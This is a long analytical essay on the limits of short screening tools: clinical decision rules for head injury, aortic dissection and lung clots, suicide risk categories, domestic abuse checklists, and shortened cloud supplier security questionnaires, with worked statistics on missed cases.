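Developers can reply, with some justification, that they state what their rules are for and that doctors who use them for something else are at fault. Magana and Kuppermann's title is very clear, and HEART is presented as a score for heart problems. *Accuracy of PECARN, CATCH, and CHALICE head injury decision rules in children* (Babl, Borland and colleagues, 2017) found that all three rules had high sensitivity "when used as designed".

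The defence works best when doctors can easily see that a patient falls outside the limits. A stab wound is obvious, and a bleeding disorder is often in the patient's records. Abuse and aortic dissection are harder, because doctors can apply the limit only if they already suspect the condition. According to Core EM, the symptoms of abusive head trauma are non-specific, and many of these children therefore see a doctor before anyone makes the diagnosis. Aortic dissection was not the working diagnosis for any of the 16 missed patients in Sweden, so a warning that a chest-pain score does not cover dissection would have been little help to their doctors.

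Limits can also become less visible when researchers summarise their results. The abstract by Holmes and colleagues lists suspected abuse among the exclusions, but its conclusion describes the PECARN rules as a safe way to reduce unnecessary scans in children with abdominal or head injuries, without repeating the exception.

There is little direct evidence that using these rules outside their limits harms patients. Babl and colleagues planned in 2014 to measure how well the three head-injury rules worked in children who did not meet each rule's criteria, and in abused children in particular. In their 2017 results, all three rules had negative predictive values above 99%, but these values are almost no guide to how the rules perform in abused children. Only 81 of the 18,913 children in the comparison group had suspected non-accidental injuries, too few to lower the values much even if a rule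 had wrongly cleared most of them. The case against relying on stated limits therefore rests mainly on how hard the excluded conditions are to recognise, not on a count of injured patients.

### A separate score for the aorta

Another way to cover an omitted condition is to give it its own screen. The aortic dissection detection risk score gives one point for a high-risk condition, such as Marfan syndrome (a disorder of connective tissue) or a known aneurysm. It gives a second point for high-risk pain, such as sudden, severe or tearing pain, and a third for a high-risk examination finding, such as low blood pressure or signs of poor blood flow to part of the body.

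Doctors often combine the score with a blood test for D-dimer, a substance the body produces when it breaks down clots. A patient with 2 or 3 points goes straight to a CT scan of the aorta. A patient with 0 or 1 has the blood test first and needs the scan only if it is positive.

The score's accuracy depends heavily on the cut-off and on what doctors combine it with. The first two rows below come from earlier pooled results in *Diagnostic accuracy of the aortic dissection detection risk score*. The others come from *The Role of Biomarkers and Clinical Prediction Tools* (Pignataro, Scafetta and colleagues, 2025).

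| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 1 or more | 94% | 40% |
| Score of 2 or more | 46% | 91% |
| Simplified score with a D-dimer cut-off that rises with age | 97.6% | 74.3% |
| Original score, the same kind of D-dimer cut-off and bedside ultrasound | 100% | 58.8% |

*Acute Lung Injury in aortic dissection* describes a study of 1,850 patients. Among those with a score of 0 or 1 and a negative D-dimer test, about 1 in 300 had acute aortic syndrome. Among those with a higher score and a negative test, 1 in 22 had it, so a negative test is not enough to rule out the syndrome in higher-scoring patients.

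When Schönbeck and colleagues applied the score and D-dimer test to their Swedish records, the combination flagged 55 of 59 patients with acute aortic syndrome, a sensitivity of 93%. They note that the score's developers designed it only for dissection. Using it for the wider group made little difference here, since sensitivity for dissection alone was 94%, but only nine of the 59 patients had one of the syndrome's other two conditions.

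The score might have helped some of the patients whom the Swedish doctors missed. The researchers had enough information to apply it to five of the 16, and all five would have qualified for a scan. But nine of the 16 never had a D-dimer test. A clot in the lung also raises D-dimer, so a high result can point doctors towards that condition instead. Doctors had first suspected such a clot in three of the five patients.

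The main drawback of a second screen is extra scans. *Accuracy of aortic dissection detection risk score and D-dimer* (Khan, Masoura and colleagues, 2023) reports that one London emergency department performed 190 scans for suspected aortic syndrome over two years and found 14 new cases, or about one for every 14 scans. *Acute Thoracic Aortic Dissection*, a study from an Australian hospital, cites research by Kelly and colleagues in which using the score would have substantially increased scanning. The increase could be very large in hospitals that see few dissections. The *Interdisciplinary German clinical practice guidelines on the management of type B aortic dissection* cite an analysis of such hospitals in which a cut-off of 1 caught every case but had a specificity of only 12.3%, so about 88 of every 100 patients without the condition would need a scan.

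The number of scans the score adds depends on which patients doctors use it for. If they applied the version with bedside ultrasound to 10,000 people with chest pain, about 17 would have acute aortic syndrome, based on the estimate of one in 580 above. With a specificity of 58.8%, doctors would scan about 4,100 people, or roughly 240 for each case. The true number might be lower, because the published specificity comes from patients already suspected of having the syndrome, and other people with chest pain may have fewer warning signs. Doctors could avoid most of these scans by using the score only when they suspect a dissection, but they would then miss patients with the syndrome when they suspect something else.

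Schönbeck and colleagues recommend developing tools that assess several dangerous causes of chest pain at once, so that doctors don't have to suspect the right one first. The researchers expect this to require large, high-quality databases because aortic syndromes are so rare.

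## How often people rated low risk come to harm

The most direct way to judge a short screen is to follow the people it clears and count how many come to harm. When the harm is rare, the count is often zero, which is easy to misread. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson imagine a hospital that starts putting low-risk heart patients in ordinary beds without heart monitors. After six months and 100 patients, none has had a cardiac arrest. The risk is probably low, but 100 patients are too few to show how low.

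### What zero misses can show

Suppose each screened-out person has the same chance p of coming to harm. The chance that n of them in a row stay well is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit for p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit for a risk at about 3/n when none of n patients has had the event. It works well when n is above 30. The hospital's 100 patients without a cardiac arrest are compatible with a risk of up to 3%.

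| Screened-out people followed, none harmed | 95% upper limit for the risk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Researchers therefore have to follow about 30,000 people rated low risk, and find no harm, to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 come to harm. If one person does, the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the number needed rises to about 47,000. The study has to enroll more people than this because the screen will flag some of them. The PECARN head-injury rule rated 45% of children low risk in its 2024 validation, so a study of that rule would need about 67,000 children to get 30,000 rated low risk.

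The upper limit is deliberately pessimistic. Quigley and colleagues suggest 2/(5n) as a single best estimate when nothing has gone wrong, which gives 0.4% for the hospital. This estimate is more useful for comparing two procedures, but the upper limit is the one to use for checking a claim that a screen is safe.

The same arithmetic applies to sensitivity, except that n is the number of true cases, which is usually much smaller. *Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network head injury clinical prediction rules* (Schonfeld, Bressan and colleagues, 2014) tested the PECARN rule on 2,439 children in the United States and Italy. Only 19 had a clinically important brain injury. The rule flagged all of them, for a sensitivity of 100% with a 95% confidence interval of 83.2% to 100%. A rule that missed one serious injury in six would still catch all 19 about 3% of the time.

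The negative predictive value in the same study had a much narrower interval, 99.6% to 100%, mainly because so few of the children had such an injury.

Obvious cases can also make a rule look better than it is. *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine* (Morgenstern, 2023) describes a rule for deciding which patients who have fainted can go home. Its developers reported a sensitivity of 96% to 98%. A later study by other researchers found 89%, but most of the patients counted as successes for the rule had become seriously ill while still in the emergency department, where staff could see the problem. Without those patients, the sensitivity was 69%, which is the relevant figure for someone about to be sent home.

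### Harm that follow-up does not find

The rule of three assumes that researchers find every case of harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of treatments, advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. These questions are especially important for screened-out people, who have not had the full assessment. Researchers usually depend on phone calls, medical records or return visits to learn whether these people came to harm.

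If follow-up finds only a share f of the harm, a count of zero sets a limit on f × p, and the limit for p itself becomes

p ≈ 3/(fn)

If researchers find 60% of cases, following 30,000 people and recording no harm shows only that the risk is below about 1 in 6,000. To show that it is below about 1 in 10,000, they would need to follow 50,000 people and record no harm. In practice, researchers seldom know what share of cases they find.

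Losing people from a study distorts its results more when the loss is related to the harm. Someone who has died, or has gone to a different hospital, is harder to reach by phone than someone who is well. Suppose a screen clears 1,000 people and researchers reach 970, all of them unharmed. Based on those 970, the upper limit for the risk is about 0.3%. If three of the other 30 have died, the true count is three in 1,000 and the upper limit is nearly 0.8%.

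### The PERC rule for blood clots in the lung

Few studies have compared what happens to patients with and without a screening rule. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic* (Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues, 2017) found only 27 randomised trials, up to September 2016, of rules that help doctors make a diagnosis. Most measured doctors' decisions, such as whether to order a test, and few reported what happened to patients.

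A later trial, *Effect of the Pulmonary Embolism Rule-Out Criteria on Subsequent Thromboembolic Events* (Freund and colleagues, 2018), tested the eight signs described earlier (PERC) in 14 French emergency departments. Each department used the rule for six months and usual care for another six, in random order, with a two-month gap between them. The patients had chest pain or breathlessness, and their doctors put the chance of a clot below 15%.

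Under usual care, doctors gave these patients a D-dimer blood test, then a CT scan if it was positive. During the PERC periods, patients with none of the eight signs had neither test. Some of the results below come from *PROPER*, Wiki Journal Club's summary of the trial of the same name.

| | PERC | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 962 | 954 |
| Clot diagnosed at the first visit | 14 (1.5%) | 26 (2.7%) |
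| Clot first diagnosed in the next three months | 1 | 0 |
| Had a CT scan for a clot | 13% | 23% |
| Admitted to hospital | 13% | 16% |
| Died within three months | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Before the trial, the researchers decided that PERC would be acceptable if it raised the rate of missed clots by no more than 1.5 percentage points. The observed difference was 0.1 points, with an upper limit of 0.8, so PERC met this standard. Patients also spent about 36 minutes less in the emergency department.

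The main weakness is follow-up. The analysis left out 167 patients whom the researchers had lost touch with, enrolled by mistake or not treated according to the protocol. According to EBSCO's *The Pulmonary Embolism Rule-Out Criteria without subsequent testing in a low-risk population*, the researchers also ran an analysis that counted every patient with missing data as having a missed clot. The rate was then about 3% in both groups, and the upper limit for the difference was 1.6 percentage points, just over the margin. That assumption is very harsh, since most of the missing patients were probably well. But a few clots among the 54 patients lost to follow-up could have changed the result.

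The rule also cleared only about 460 patients, the 48% of the PERC group who had none of the eight signs. The rest had the usual tests. REBEL EM's *Is it PROPER to PERC it Up?* adds that doctors tested 46 of the patients with no signs anyway. If the one missed clot was in a patient the rule had cleared, the miss rate was about 0.2%, with an upper limit of about 1%.

Doctors found 12 fewer clots at the first visit when they used PERC than with usual care, yet only one was found later. The first-visit difference could be due to chance, or usual care may have found some clots that would never have caused trouble. The trial counted very small isolated clots, many of which doctors could leave untreated, according to REBEL EM.

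A larger study, Kline's *Prospective multicenter evaluation of PERC*, gives a better estimate of the risk after a negative result. It followed 8,138 patients from 13 emergency departments for 45 days. For 1,666 of them, doctors had a low suspicion of a clot and found none of the PERC signs. Fifteen of them turned out to have a clot and one other died, a combined rate of 1.0% (95% interval 0.6% to 1.6%). Among all 8,138 patients, the rate was 7.6%.

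About one in 100 patients cleared by PERC has a clot or dies within weeks. Doctors accept this risk because testing has its own harms. REBEL EM reports that the rule's creators designed it for patients with less than a 1.8% chance of a clot, for whom further tests would not be worthwhile. EBSCO explains that a false positive blood test can lead to an unnecessary scan and then to treatment for a clot that isn't there.

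The clots that PERC misses also seem to be milder. *Safety of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria rule* (Truong, 2023) used an international registry of 48,903 patients with lung clots. Only 346 of them (0.7%) had none of the PERC signs, and these patients were less likely than the others to die of the clot within three months. But a registry of diagnosed patients makes PERC look safer than it is, because it leaves out anyone a doctor sent home based on PERC whose clot was never found.

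### Suicide risk categories

Mental health services often sort patients into low, medium and high risk of suicide. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 37 studies that had sorted patients this way and then followed them. The studies covered 315,309 people, of whom 3,114 died by suicide. Each study combined at least two risk factors other than age and sex, such as an earlier suicide attempt, depressed mood or substance use.

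Over an average of about five years, 5.5% of high-risk patients and 0.9% of lower-risk patients died by suicide. The odds of suicide were 4.84 times as high in the high-risk group. But the pooled sensitivity was 56%, so 44% of the suicides were among patients rated lower risk.

"Lower risk" is also relative. A rate of 0.9% over five years is roughly 170 deaths per 100,000 people a year. *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture* (Beezhold, Porter and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2023 suicide rate for the whole United Kingdom as 11.4 per 100,000. Patients in the lower-risk groups died by suicide around 15 times as often as the general public, though the comparison is rough because the studies came from several countries.

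The pooled figures combine studies with very different results, with odds ratios ranging from 1.02, which is almost no difference between the groups, to 37. Large and colleagues also found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and correcting for this reduced the pooled odds ratio to 3.18. Predictions were no better in newer studies or in models with more risk factors.

Some features of the research could make the categories look worse than they are. Staff may have given high-risk patients extra help that prevented some deaths. When a study reported several cut-offs, Large and colleagues used the one with the highest proportion of suicides in the high-risk group. This choice favours strict cut-offs, which leave more of the suicides in the lower-risk group. A looser cut-off would have caught more of them, but would also have put many more patients in the high-risk group.

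Beezhold and colleagues cite a national study of Danish psychiatric inpatients in which only 12% of suicides were among high-risk patients. Clinicians' own judgement also seems to miss many people who come to harm. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of clinicians' predictions about patients leaving hospital. Of the patients who later harmed themselves, 70% were people the clinicians had not considered at risk.

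In 2022 England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advised clinicians not to use risk scales, or low, medium and high risk categories, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. Lundahl (2025) argues in *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* that the guideline is ambiguous, because it still calls for a "risk formulation" based on much the same information. British clinicians still use risk ratings widely, and many other countries require them.

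Teismann and colleagues reach a similar conclusion to NICE. They recommend asking patients what led to the crisis, how severe their suicidal thoughts are now and what would help them feel safer. An Australian mental health service that replaced risk categories with a similar approach had 35% fewer repeat visits for suicide attempts. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes may explain some of the fall.

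### Domestic abuse checklists

Police also grade people by their risk of serious violence. Many officers in England and Wales have used the DASH (domestic abuse, stalking and harassment, and honour-based violence) form. After asking its 27 questions, the officer grades the victim's risk as standard, medium or high. A high grade normally leads to a meeting where police, social services and other agencies plan how to protect the victim. Victims with lower grades usually get less help.

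The American nursing researcher Jacquelyn Campbell developed the Danger Assessment, a set of 20 questions about a woman's danger of being killed by her partner. Shorter forms include an 11-question version for police and a five-question version for settings such as hospitals.

Reviews of English police records have found killings and serious assaults among couples graded standard or medium risk, and among couples the police had never assessed. Because these reviews start with the violence and look back at the grade, they can show what share of the worst cases officers had graded high, but not how often victims with lower grades come to serious harm.

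Suppose police officers grade 5,000 victims as high risk and 45,000 as standard or medium. Over the next year, their partners try to kill ten of the victims graded high and 20 of the others. Two-thirds of the attempts are therefore on victims who were not graded high. But the risk is 1 in 500 for victims graded high and 1 in 2,250 for the rest, so the grades do separate more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones.

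Real figures would be harder to interpret. Victims do not report all later violence, so police records miss some of it. If the agencies' plans protect victims graded high, they also prevent some of the attacks that would have shown the grade was right. The short forms of the Danger Assessment have the same problems, and a low number of later police reports would not be enough to show that people with low scores are safe.

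### Why PERC does better

PERC and the suicide categories differ most in how much a low rating reduces a person's risk. The negative likelihood ratio measures this:

LR− = (1 − Se)/Sp

The odds of harm after a low rating are the odds before the screen multiplied by LR−. In Kline's study, low suspicion and a negative PERC result together had a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 21.9%, so LR− is 0.12 and a low rating cuts the odds of a clot to about an eighth of their earlier level. The pooled suicide categories had a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%, so their LR− is 0.56 and a low rating cuts the odds of suicide to just over half.

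The table applies both sets of figures to 10,000 people, 200 of whom have the outcome.

| | Low suspicion and negative PERC | Suicide risk categories |
|---|---|---|
| People rated low or lower risk | 2,151 | 7,830 |
| Cases among them | 5 of 200 | 88 of 200 |
| Rate of harm among them | 0.2% | 1.1% |

PERC misses few cases partly because it clears few people. The rest have a blood test and, if necessary, a scan that can show whether they have a clot. Mental health services could also set a much lower threshold for high risk, but they would then flag most of their patients and have no comparable test to sort them further.

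Doctors use PERC to rule out a clot that would already be in the body, whereas suicide depends partly on what happens after the assessment. Beezhold and colleagues point out that most people who later die by suicide have not yet decided to when a clinician assesses them. Suicidal thoughts can also change quickly. Teismann and colleagues report that 50% to 60% of people who have such thoughts do not tell anyone. In the surveys they cite, 11% to 17% of people who had attempted suicide said they had neither thought about it nor planned it beforehand.

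Teismann and colleagues say prediction fails mainly because suicide is rare. This rarity explains the false alarms well. They combined the accuracy figures from Large and colleagues with suicide rates among patients who had just left psychiatric hospital. For each time a high-risk rating was right, it would be wrong about 77 times over a year and about 660 times over a single week.

Risk categories miss 44% of suicides because the risk factors behind them are weak predictors, not because suicide is rare. Teismann and colleagues quote the psychologist Craig Bryan's example of a scale with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If everyone in the United States took it, only 1.3% of the people it flagged would die by suicide, but it would miss only one suicide in 100, however rare suicide was.

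A high negative predictive value can hide these misses, as it does for the PHQ-2. About 0.06% of psychiatric patients die by suicide in the first week after leaving hospital. With the pooled accuracy figures, the negative predictive value for that week would be about 99.97%, yet 44% of the deaths would be in the lower-risk group.

The consequences of a low rating differ too. A patient rated low risk on PERC isn't tested for pulmonary embolism, but the doctor can still look for other causes of the chest pain. In the French trial, staff told all patients to come back if their symptoms returned or got worse. Teismann and colleagues report that after a low suicide risk rating, services typically do little to prevent suicide, and in the worst cases the patient gets no treatment or almost no follow-up after leaving hospital.

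### What a high-risk rating can still offer

The categories do distinguish groups with different suicide rates. High-risk patients in the pooled studies died by suicide about six times as often as the others, and Large and colleagues mention a model for American soldiers leaving psychiatric hospital that achieved an odds ratio of 22. Even Teismann and colleagues accept that such models might help health systems direct prevention to higher-risk groups. Similarly, people who give a positive answer to the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts are at higher risk, although most never attempt suicide.

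The value of this information depends on what services do with it. Offering high-risk patients an extra phone call or a safety plan could prevent some deaths and would do little harm to the 95% who would not have died by suicide. Compulsory admission is much harder to justify on the same evidence, and Lundahl argues that it may increase the risk for some patients.

Some researchers suggest that services could save money by leaving lower-risk patients out of further interventions, because few of them die by suicide. Lundahl objects that about half of the people who die by suicide would be in the excluded group, and that many others in it need psychiatric care for reasons unrelated to suicide. The objection is strong. The sixfold difference is a good reason to give high-risk patients more help, but it doesn't justify withdrawing help from lower-risk patients, who still die by suicide far more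 often than the general public.

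## What shortened security questionnaires leave out

Companies screen suppliers much as clinics screen patients. A company that wants to use a cloud service can rarely inspect it, so it sends the supplier a security questionnaire and relies on the answers. Companies often rate suppliers by risk first, for example by how much company data the supplier will hold. High-risk suppliers get a long questionnaire and perhaps an audit, while low-risk ones get a short questionnaire or none.

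The Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ), published by an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, is one of the best-known long forms. Its yes/no questions follow the Alliance's list of recommended security measures, or controls. Suppliers can publish their answers in the Alliance's STAR registry for any buyer to read. The Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG), also common, covers a supplier's whole business, including staffing and physical security. ComplyDog, a compliance software company, describes the SIG as broad and the CAIQ as narrow but deep on cloud services. Both questionnaires also have shorter "Lite" versions.

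CAIQ-Lite was created after customers complained about the length of the full questionnaire. In Cloud Security Alliance's *CAIQ-Lite* (2022), Nick Sorenson, chief executive of Whistic, says they found it laborious to work through 295 questions. Sorenson recommends the full form for any supplier willing to complete it. But many buyers have no time to assess low-risk suppliers at all, and without a short form they would ask those suppliers nothing.

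That is a good argument for using CAIQ-Lite where a buyer would otherwise do nothing. Christiansen suggests using it as a first step that sends some suppliers on to the full CAIQ, and Rocketdocs reports that buyers use both CAIQ-Lite and SIG Lite as a first-pass screen. The dropped questions matter more in a first-pass screen, because a supplier that passes may never have to answer them. Christiansen also lists quick checks on suppliers that a buyer has already flagged as questionable, but those suppliers most need the full form.

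### How the developers chose the questions

The first version of CAIQ-Lite, released in March 2019, had 73 questions. According to *Introducing CAIQ-Lite* (Christiansen, 2019), the developers wanted no more than 100 and kept at least one from each of the CAIQ's 16 domains, such as encryption or human resources. They drew on feedback from members and customers, a panel of security professionals, and research behind Whistic's own scoring algorithm. Sorenson says the panel had more than 600 people and that statistical analysis of their responses showed which questions were most relevant to assessing suppliers.

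The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how much weight it gives to severity. Ranking questions by their average score can push rare risks down the list, as the statistical methods described earlier do. Suppose 600 professionals score each question from 1 to 5, and all give a 3 to a question about written policies. A question about data centres in earthquake zones gets a 2 from 540 of them and a 5 from the 60 whose companies depend on a single site. Its average is 2.3, so it ranks below the policy question even though a tenth of the panel gave it the top score.

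For later editions, the Alliance instead picked a short list of controls first and then derived the questions from them. Cloud Security Alliance's *CCMV4-Lite* (2023) explains that the first candidate controls came from the Alliance's 2022 report on the top threats to cloud services, and that a working group then reviewed them. In Skoutaris (2023), *CCM-Lite based on CCM V4 set for Open Peer Review*, the programme manager gave the same account to a member who asked about the criteria.

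The short form has also grown, from 124 questions in the June 2024 edition (Cloud Security Alliance, 2024) to 138 in the January 2026 edition. The full form shrank to 261 questions in version 4 but has 283 in version 4.1, according to The Art of Service.

| Short form released | Questions in short form | Questions in full form | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 73 | 295 | 25% |
| June 2024 | 124 | 261 | 48% |
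| January 2026 | 138 | 283 | 49% |

Starting from a list of threats is better than asking professionals which questions seem relevant, because it ties each control to something that can go wrong. But the list covered leading threats, and the Alliance said it aimed to protect small, low-risk organisations from common attacks. It also said explicitly that the short list of controls was not meant to give the same protection as the full one.

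Buyers may not notice that limit. Cloud Security Alliance's *CCM Lite* describes the selected controls as ones any organisation should have, whatever its risk profile. This is sensible as a minimum, but a hurried buyer could take it to mean the controls are enough. Since October 2024, the STAR registry has accepted entries based on the short list as well as the full one.

### Keeping every domain

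The Cloud Security Alliance's *Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire v3.1 Detailed Changelog* marks which questions carried over unchanged from the 295-question version. Comparing those questions with the 73 in the first short form, from 2019, shows what the short form dropped. Every dropped question in the table below was in the 295-question version.

| Domain | Questions kept | What some of them cover | Examples of dropped questions |
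|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and access | 9 | Removing access that staff no longer need | Whether customers can use multifactor login |
| Business continuity | 6 | Testing recovery plans and backups | Whether any data centre is in a place prone to floods, earthquakes or similar disasters |
| Application security | 4 | Checking code for security defects | Whether the supplier's own software suppliers follow secure development standards |
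| Supply chain | 4 | Security terms in contracts with third parties | Whether the supplier reviews security across its supply chain every year, and whether the review includes every partner |
| Threats and vulnerabilities | 3 | Anti-malware software and rapid patching | Whether the supplier regularly scans its networks, applications and operating systems for weaknesses |
| Change control | 2 | User documentation and unauthorised software | How the supplier deals with reported bugs, and whether it removes test code before release |

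A shortened questionnaire can keep every domain and still leave out many of the ways a supplier can fail within one. The 295-question version had at least 28 questions about mobile devices. CAIQ-Lite kept one, which is enough for mobile security to count as one of the 16 domains covered. That question asks whether the supplier can restrict devices to approved apps. A supplier could answer yes and still have staff carrying customer data on unencrypted phones that nobody can wipe remotely if they are lost.

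Change control is an even clearer case, because neither of its two remaining questions covers how the supplier tests a change before sending it to customers. One asks whether documentation explains how to install and use the product, and the other asks whether the supplier controls unauthorised software on its own systems.

Some of the remaining questions partly make up for those that were cut. The short form still asks about penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, and these can find some of the weaknesses that regular scans would. It also asks whether the supplier uses measures such as two-factor login for staff who manage its virtual machines, though that does not protect customers' accounts. But a supplier could give reassuring answers to all 73 questions even if its only data centre were on a flood plain and it did not check the companies that write its software.

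A questionnaire can save time without removing topics. In the UK government's *CSM SAQ Level 3*, a questionnaire for suppliers, a company that has no process for checking whether its security measures work can skip the next four questions, which are about that process. The buyer loses little information, because it already knows from the first answer that the process is missing.

### Tests of short lists of controls

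Independent research on shortened supplier questionnaires is scarce, but researchers have studied short lists of security controls, which raise a similar problem. The best-known British list is Cyber Essentials, a government certification scheme based on five controls: firewalls, secure settings, user access control, malware protection, and prompt software updates. Companies need the certificate to bid for some government contracts.

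The five controls came from a study of real attacks. According to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of its forerunners investigated attacks on several large organisations and concluded that one or more of the controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. The attackers were capable but did not use advanced techniques.

In *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness*, Such, Vidler and colleagues (2015) tested the list on a broader sample. They randomly selected 200 known software vulnerabilities from 2013 and 2014 and assessed whether the controls would protect against each one. Later accounts of their result differ. A UK government evaluation says the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities originating from the internet. In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) say the controls completely mitigated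 131 of the 200, or about 66%.

The higher figure probably includes vulnerabilities that the controls only partly mitigated. If so, these make up about a third of the sample, and an attacker might still have been able to exploit some of them. The 99% figure is nevertheless more widely cited, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified* repeats it without mentioning partial mitigation.

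A random sample gives a fair estimate of how many vulnerabilities the controls deal with, but it counts each one equally, however much damage it could do. A type that makes up one in 200 vulnerabilities would appear in the sample once on average. Such and colleagues also found the controls effective against three notorious flaws of the time, Heartbleed, ShellShock and Superfish. This gives some reassurance about severe cases, although three examples are very few.

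Badva and colleagues studied confidential reports of 50 real breaches from a security company, 45 of which had enough detail to use. For each of the 45, they drew a fault tree, which is a diagram of the events that led to the breach, and marked where a control could have stopped it. One researcher drew each tree, a second checked it, and a third helped settle disagreements.

The five Cyber Essentials controls could have stopped most of the attacks at an early stage. Once attackers were further inside a network, organisations often needed measures the scheme leaves out, including backups, staff awareness training, and logging and monitoring. In one attack, criminals using Black Basta, a type of ransomware used to lock files and demand payment, also stole data and shut down servers. The report on that attack did not establish whether they got in through a software flaw or a phishing email.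 Updates would have helped if it was a software flaw, and training staff not to click on suspicious links might have helped if it was phishing.

These findings are judgements about what would have happened, and they come from the clients of a single company, but they point to a systematic gap. Many of the missing measures limit the damage after a break-in, so a company that follows only the short list may suffer fewer breaches but be poorly prepared for those that happen. CAIQ-Lite covers these measures better than Cyber Essentials because it kept questions about backups, security log reviews and incident response plans.

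The Center for Internet Security (CIS) in the United States publishes a longer list of security measures, divided into three groups. Help Net Security's *Cyber defense* explains that the groups reflect how difficult and expensive the measures are to implement. The first group contains 56 measures, according to an interview published by Tripwire, and CIS recommends it as a minimum for every organisation.

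To test the first group, CIS identified five leading types of attack from an industry report on data breaches and listed the techniques that attackers use in each. It then counted how many of those techniques the 56 measures defend against. CIS (2021) reports these shares:

| Type of attack | Techniques covered by the first group |
|---|---|
| Web application hacking | 86% |
| Misuse of access by insiders | 86% |
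| Targeted intrusions | 83% |
| Ransomware | 78% |
| Other malware | 77% |

According to CIS, the first group of measures covers 78% of ransomware techniques, and the full list covers 92%. The extra measures therefore cover nearly two-thirds of the techniques that the first group misses.

It is hard to turn these percentages into a share of attacks stopped, because an attack usually combines several techniques and blocking one may be enough to stop it. If an attack needed five techniques and each had an independent 22% chance of being uncovered, only about one attack in 1,900 would meet no defence. But skilled attackers can look for a route made up entirely of uncovered techniques, and the most capable attackers, who may do the most damage, are best at finding one. The analysis also covers only leading types of attack, and CIS was assessing its own list.

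### Whether good answers predict fewer incidents

A more direct test would follow organisations with good and bad answers and count their security incidents. Some published differences look large. Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials* cites insurers' research in which organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls were 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. The NCSC describes a large wealth management company that asked more than 2,800 partner businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, a version of the certificate with independent testing. Security incidents then fell by about 80%.

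Neither figure shows how much of the difference the controls caused. Government Technology does not explain how the insurers reached their figure, and organisations that seek a certificate may be more careful in other ways. The wealth manager's result compares incidents before and after the change, without a similar group of businesses that stayed uncertified, so something else the company did at the same time could explain part of the fall.

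Claim counts also provide little information about the rarest and most expensive claims. Suppose a group of uncertified companies makes 100 claims in a year, 99 costing £50,000 each and one costing £10 million. A similar certified group makes 92% fewer claims, but one of its eight claims also costs £10 million, and the other seven cost £50,000 each. The certified group's total losses are £10.35 million, only 31% less than the uncertified group's £14.95 million.

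CAIQ-Lite's developers do not seem to have tested it against incidents. When asked in the 2022 interview what research had gone into validating the short form, Sorenson mentioned the 16 domains, the Alliance's internal research, customer feedback and the panel. All of these concern which questions people think are important. No public study appears to have examined whether suppliers with poor answers to the dropped questions have more breaches.

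Researchers could attempt such a study with the STAR registry, which contains full questionnaires that suppliers completed before incidents occurred. As in medicine, they would have few severe cases to study. If one supplier in 1,000 had a severe incident each year, following 1,000 suppliers for five years would yield about five cases. Answers may also vary too little to separate good suppliers from bad ones, since a company that publishes a questionnaire to win customers has an incentive to answer yes wherever it honestly can.

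A yes can also mean different things. One four-person company answered yes to CAIQ-Lite's question about background checks on staff and explained that they all knew each other very well. That may be reasonable for four people, but a buyer who saw only the yes or no answers would not know there had been no formal check.

### Three incidents and the questions about them

Large incidents can show whether a questionnaire missed a risk because it was shortened. A relevant question might have been only in the full form, in neither form, or in both but with an answer that would have been of little use to the buyer. The table compares three incidents with the 2019 short form and full forms from versions 3.1 and 4.0.2.

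| Incident | 2019 short form | Full form |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | No question about checking software suppliers' development practices | Asks about those practices, but not about tampering while a program is being built |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | No question about testing changes | Asks about testing and reversing changes, but its change-control questions do not mention releasing them in stages |
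| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Asks about access to source code | Asks about access to source code, but version 3.1 has no question about access tokens held for customers |

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Attackers, whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence, inserted malicious code into Orion updates while the company was building them. About 18,000 customers received the affected updates in 2020, and the attackers then broke into a much smaller number of them, including several US government agencies.

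The short form had dropped the questions relevant to a company buying cloud services from a supplier that used SolarWinds' Orion software. The full CAIQ asks whether a cloud supplier verifies that its software suppliers follow industry standards for secure development, and whether it reviews risks that its partners inherit from their own suppliers. Honest answers could have revealed that a supplier never vetted companies like SolarWinds.

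The questions probably would not have revealed the SolarWinds attack. The attackers inserted malicious code while the company's Orion software was being built, so reviews of the stored source code could have missed it. Version 3.1 of the questionnaire has no question about whether a finished program matches the code that developers reviewed. A supplier checking on SolarWinds would also have relied largely on the company's own account of its security. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds in 2023, alleging that it had overstated its security. SolarWinds called the lawsuit legally and factually flawed. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in 2025.

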